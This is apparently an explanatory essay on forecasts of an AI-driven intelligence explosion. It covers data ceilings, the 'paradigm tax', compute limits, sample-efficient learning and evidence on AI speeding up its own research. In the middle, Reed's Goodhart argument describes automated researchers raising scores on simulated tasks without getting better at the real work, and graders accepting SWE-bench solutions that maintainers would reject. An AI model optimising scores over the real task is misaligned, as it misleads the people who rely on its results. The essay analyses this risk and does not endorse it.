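One difficulty is what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. Developers have improved their data by removing bad text and paying better experts. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. But once a model learns from the best work people can produce, hiring better experts can't improve the data further. AI then has to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual, or set itself harder tasks.

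Forethought thinks AI can progress beyond human knowledge because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Reinforcement learning already produces better-than-human work in some fields. In many fields, training data has also been approaching the limit of human knowledge for some time, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the limit probably has little effect.

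The other difficulty is that if AI invents a replacement for the Transformer, models will have little material to learn it from. They understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A model that needs many examples won't learn much from a single paper, so AI would have to write a large and varied body of material about each new technique. Forethought calls this extra work a *paradigm tax*. Epoch AI may have observed a small case of it when it gave Claude Fable 5 the paper describing the training method SDPO and the model still couldn't match the original result.

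Forethought expects progress to accelerate anyway because these handicaps slow every improvement about equally. Suppose that without them one improvement takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3 and so on, for a total of 24 months. If each takes 50% longer, the series becomes 18 months, 9, 4.5 and so on, for a total of 36 months, but each improvement still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

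This argument depends on the handicap staying the same. If it doubled with each step, because AI's techniques moved further from anything people had written about, every step in the example would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought is optimistic because once models can learn a technique without a large human literature, the lack of one no longer matters for later techniques.

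Forethought considers a shortage of computing power a more serious threat. Some improvements to AI software help only when developers also train larger models. Forethought says that if progress would have been half as fast without growth in training runs, this could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Gundlach and colleagues attributed about 72% of the efficiency gain they studied, counted in doublings, to changes whose value grows with scale. Their figure depends on a long extrapolation, but it is still a reason to take this threat seriously.

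### Can AI find a better way to learn?

Forethought's forecast for the rest of the economy depends on AI finding a learning method about as sample-efficient as the human brain, or more so. In that case, developers wouldn't need millions of examples of every job. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience per occupation to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would then learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

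The brain shows that such a method is possible. Forethought adds that learning methods transfer much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both games, and the Transformer, invented for text, also works for images and robot control. But Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become so far.

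Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers would solve this problem. He argues that people have worked on it for most of a century, and that the automated researchers would lack the basic learning ability of a child. He compares the plan to selling every item at a loss and hoping to make it up in volume.

An inventor doesn't need to have the ability she is trying to build, though. People designed airplanes without being able to fly. Kokotajlo adds that AI could speed up ordinary research. If a human-like learning method is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, automating research after a few years of ordinary progress could shorten the remaining 5 to 15 years to 1 to 3. Since Patel wrote, AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and they did it without learning as a child does. So the length of time that people have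 worked on a problem is weaker evidence of how hard it will be for AI than it seemed in 2025.

But a computer can check a proof in minutes, while a learning method that works in a small experiment can fail in a large one. AI has also done worse in tests of invention in machine learning than in mathematics. The best summer model in Epoch AI's test achieved only 15% of the gain from a method that people had invented. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined public speed records for training small models, including the nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 contests. Language models had contributed to some of the records, but the rate of improvement had not clearly changed. METR found this puzzling because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January that a simple model, using very little computing power, improved on the best known results for all five optimization problems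 they tried.

These contests measure training speed rather than sample efficiency, and they ended before the latest models came out. They are still evidence against the idea that skill at programming and mathematics quickly leads to better learning methods.

Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that better sample efficiency wouldn't be enough, because the relevant data doesn't exist for most tasks. The internet contains millions of programs, which are direct examples of the work a programmer does. It also contains advice on negotiating or raising money from investors, but hardly any complete records of people doing those things. Training on the advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

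Reed thinks simulations wouldn't fill the gap, because nobody can simulate what customers or voters want before they choose. Researchers sealed in a data center might raise their scores on a simulated version of a job without getting better at the job itself. He names this outcome after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. His example is that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. He also doubts that such researchers could recognize the best learning method without testing it on a variety of real problems.

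Forethought has a reasonable answer to that last point. AI companies could develop a method on programming and mathematics, then test it on video games, accounting software and a few real jobs. They could also learn from their customers and their own research, so they wouldn't really be sealed off.

Reed's argument is stronger for tasks whose results take years to appear, such as entering a new market. Even an AI that needs one example instead of 1,000 would have to wait years for that example. Recordings would teach AI how people currently do a job, but not what would have happened if those people had acted differently.

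Even if Forethought is right about learning methods, automation could spread at very different speeds across different kinds of work. Routine accounting has plenty of records and quick feedback, while business strategy has few comparable cases and slow feedback. Patel expects most progress after AGI to come from models that learn while doing jobs throughout the economy and then pool what they have learned. He also expects diminishing returns, since the millionth automated consultant would probably learn little that the others hadn't.

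### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

All the faster forecasts assume that AI will speed up AI research. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and greater investment.

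Less than two months later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covers AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, so his statement doesn't necessarily contradict the report. AI could contribute a great deal without speeding up the lab's progress if further improvements were also becoming harder to find. The lab's pace may also have changed between October and late November.

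Speeding up one part of research has a limited effect on the whole. If programming takes 30% of the time a project needs and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long, a speedup of about 1.4 times. Most of the remaining time would go to running experiments and deciding what to try. AI has to improve at those too to make research much faster.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there and estimated how much faster the company's models are now improving on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, though other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of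 the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The report nevertheless changed some forecasts sharply. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive before 2029. This is roughly when a company would rather use only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They calculate from METR's estimates that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their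 August model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

They reach 2027 partly by extrapolating a recent trend in research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. This gives July or September 2027, while extrapolating from staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Even if a model's taste improves only in areas where it has practiced, the trend could continue in AI research, because companies have a strong incentive to provide that practice.

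But METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and a superhuman researcher would also have to handle tasks that aren't well specified. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies that tested agents on such tasks. Kirgis and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) that the agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the people who had originally studied those questions rejected both results.
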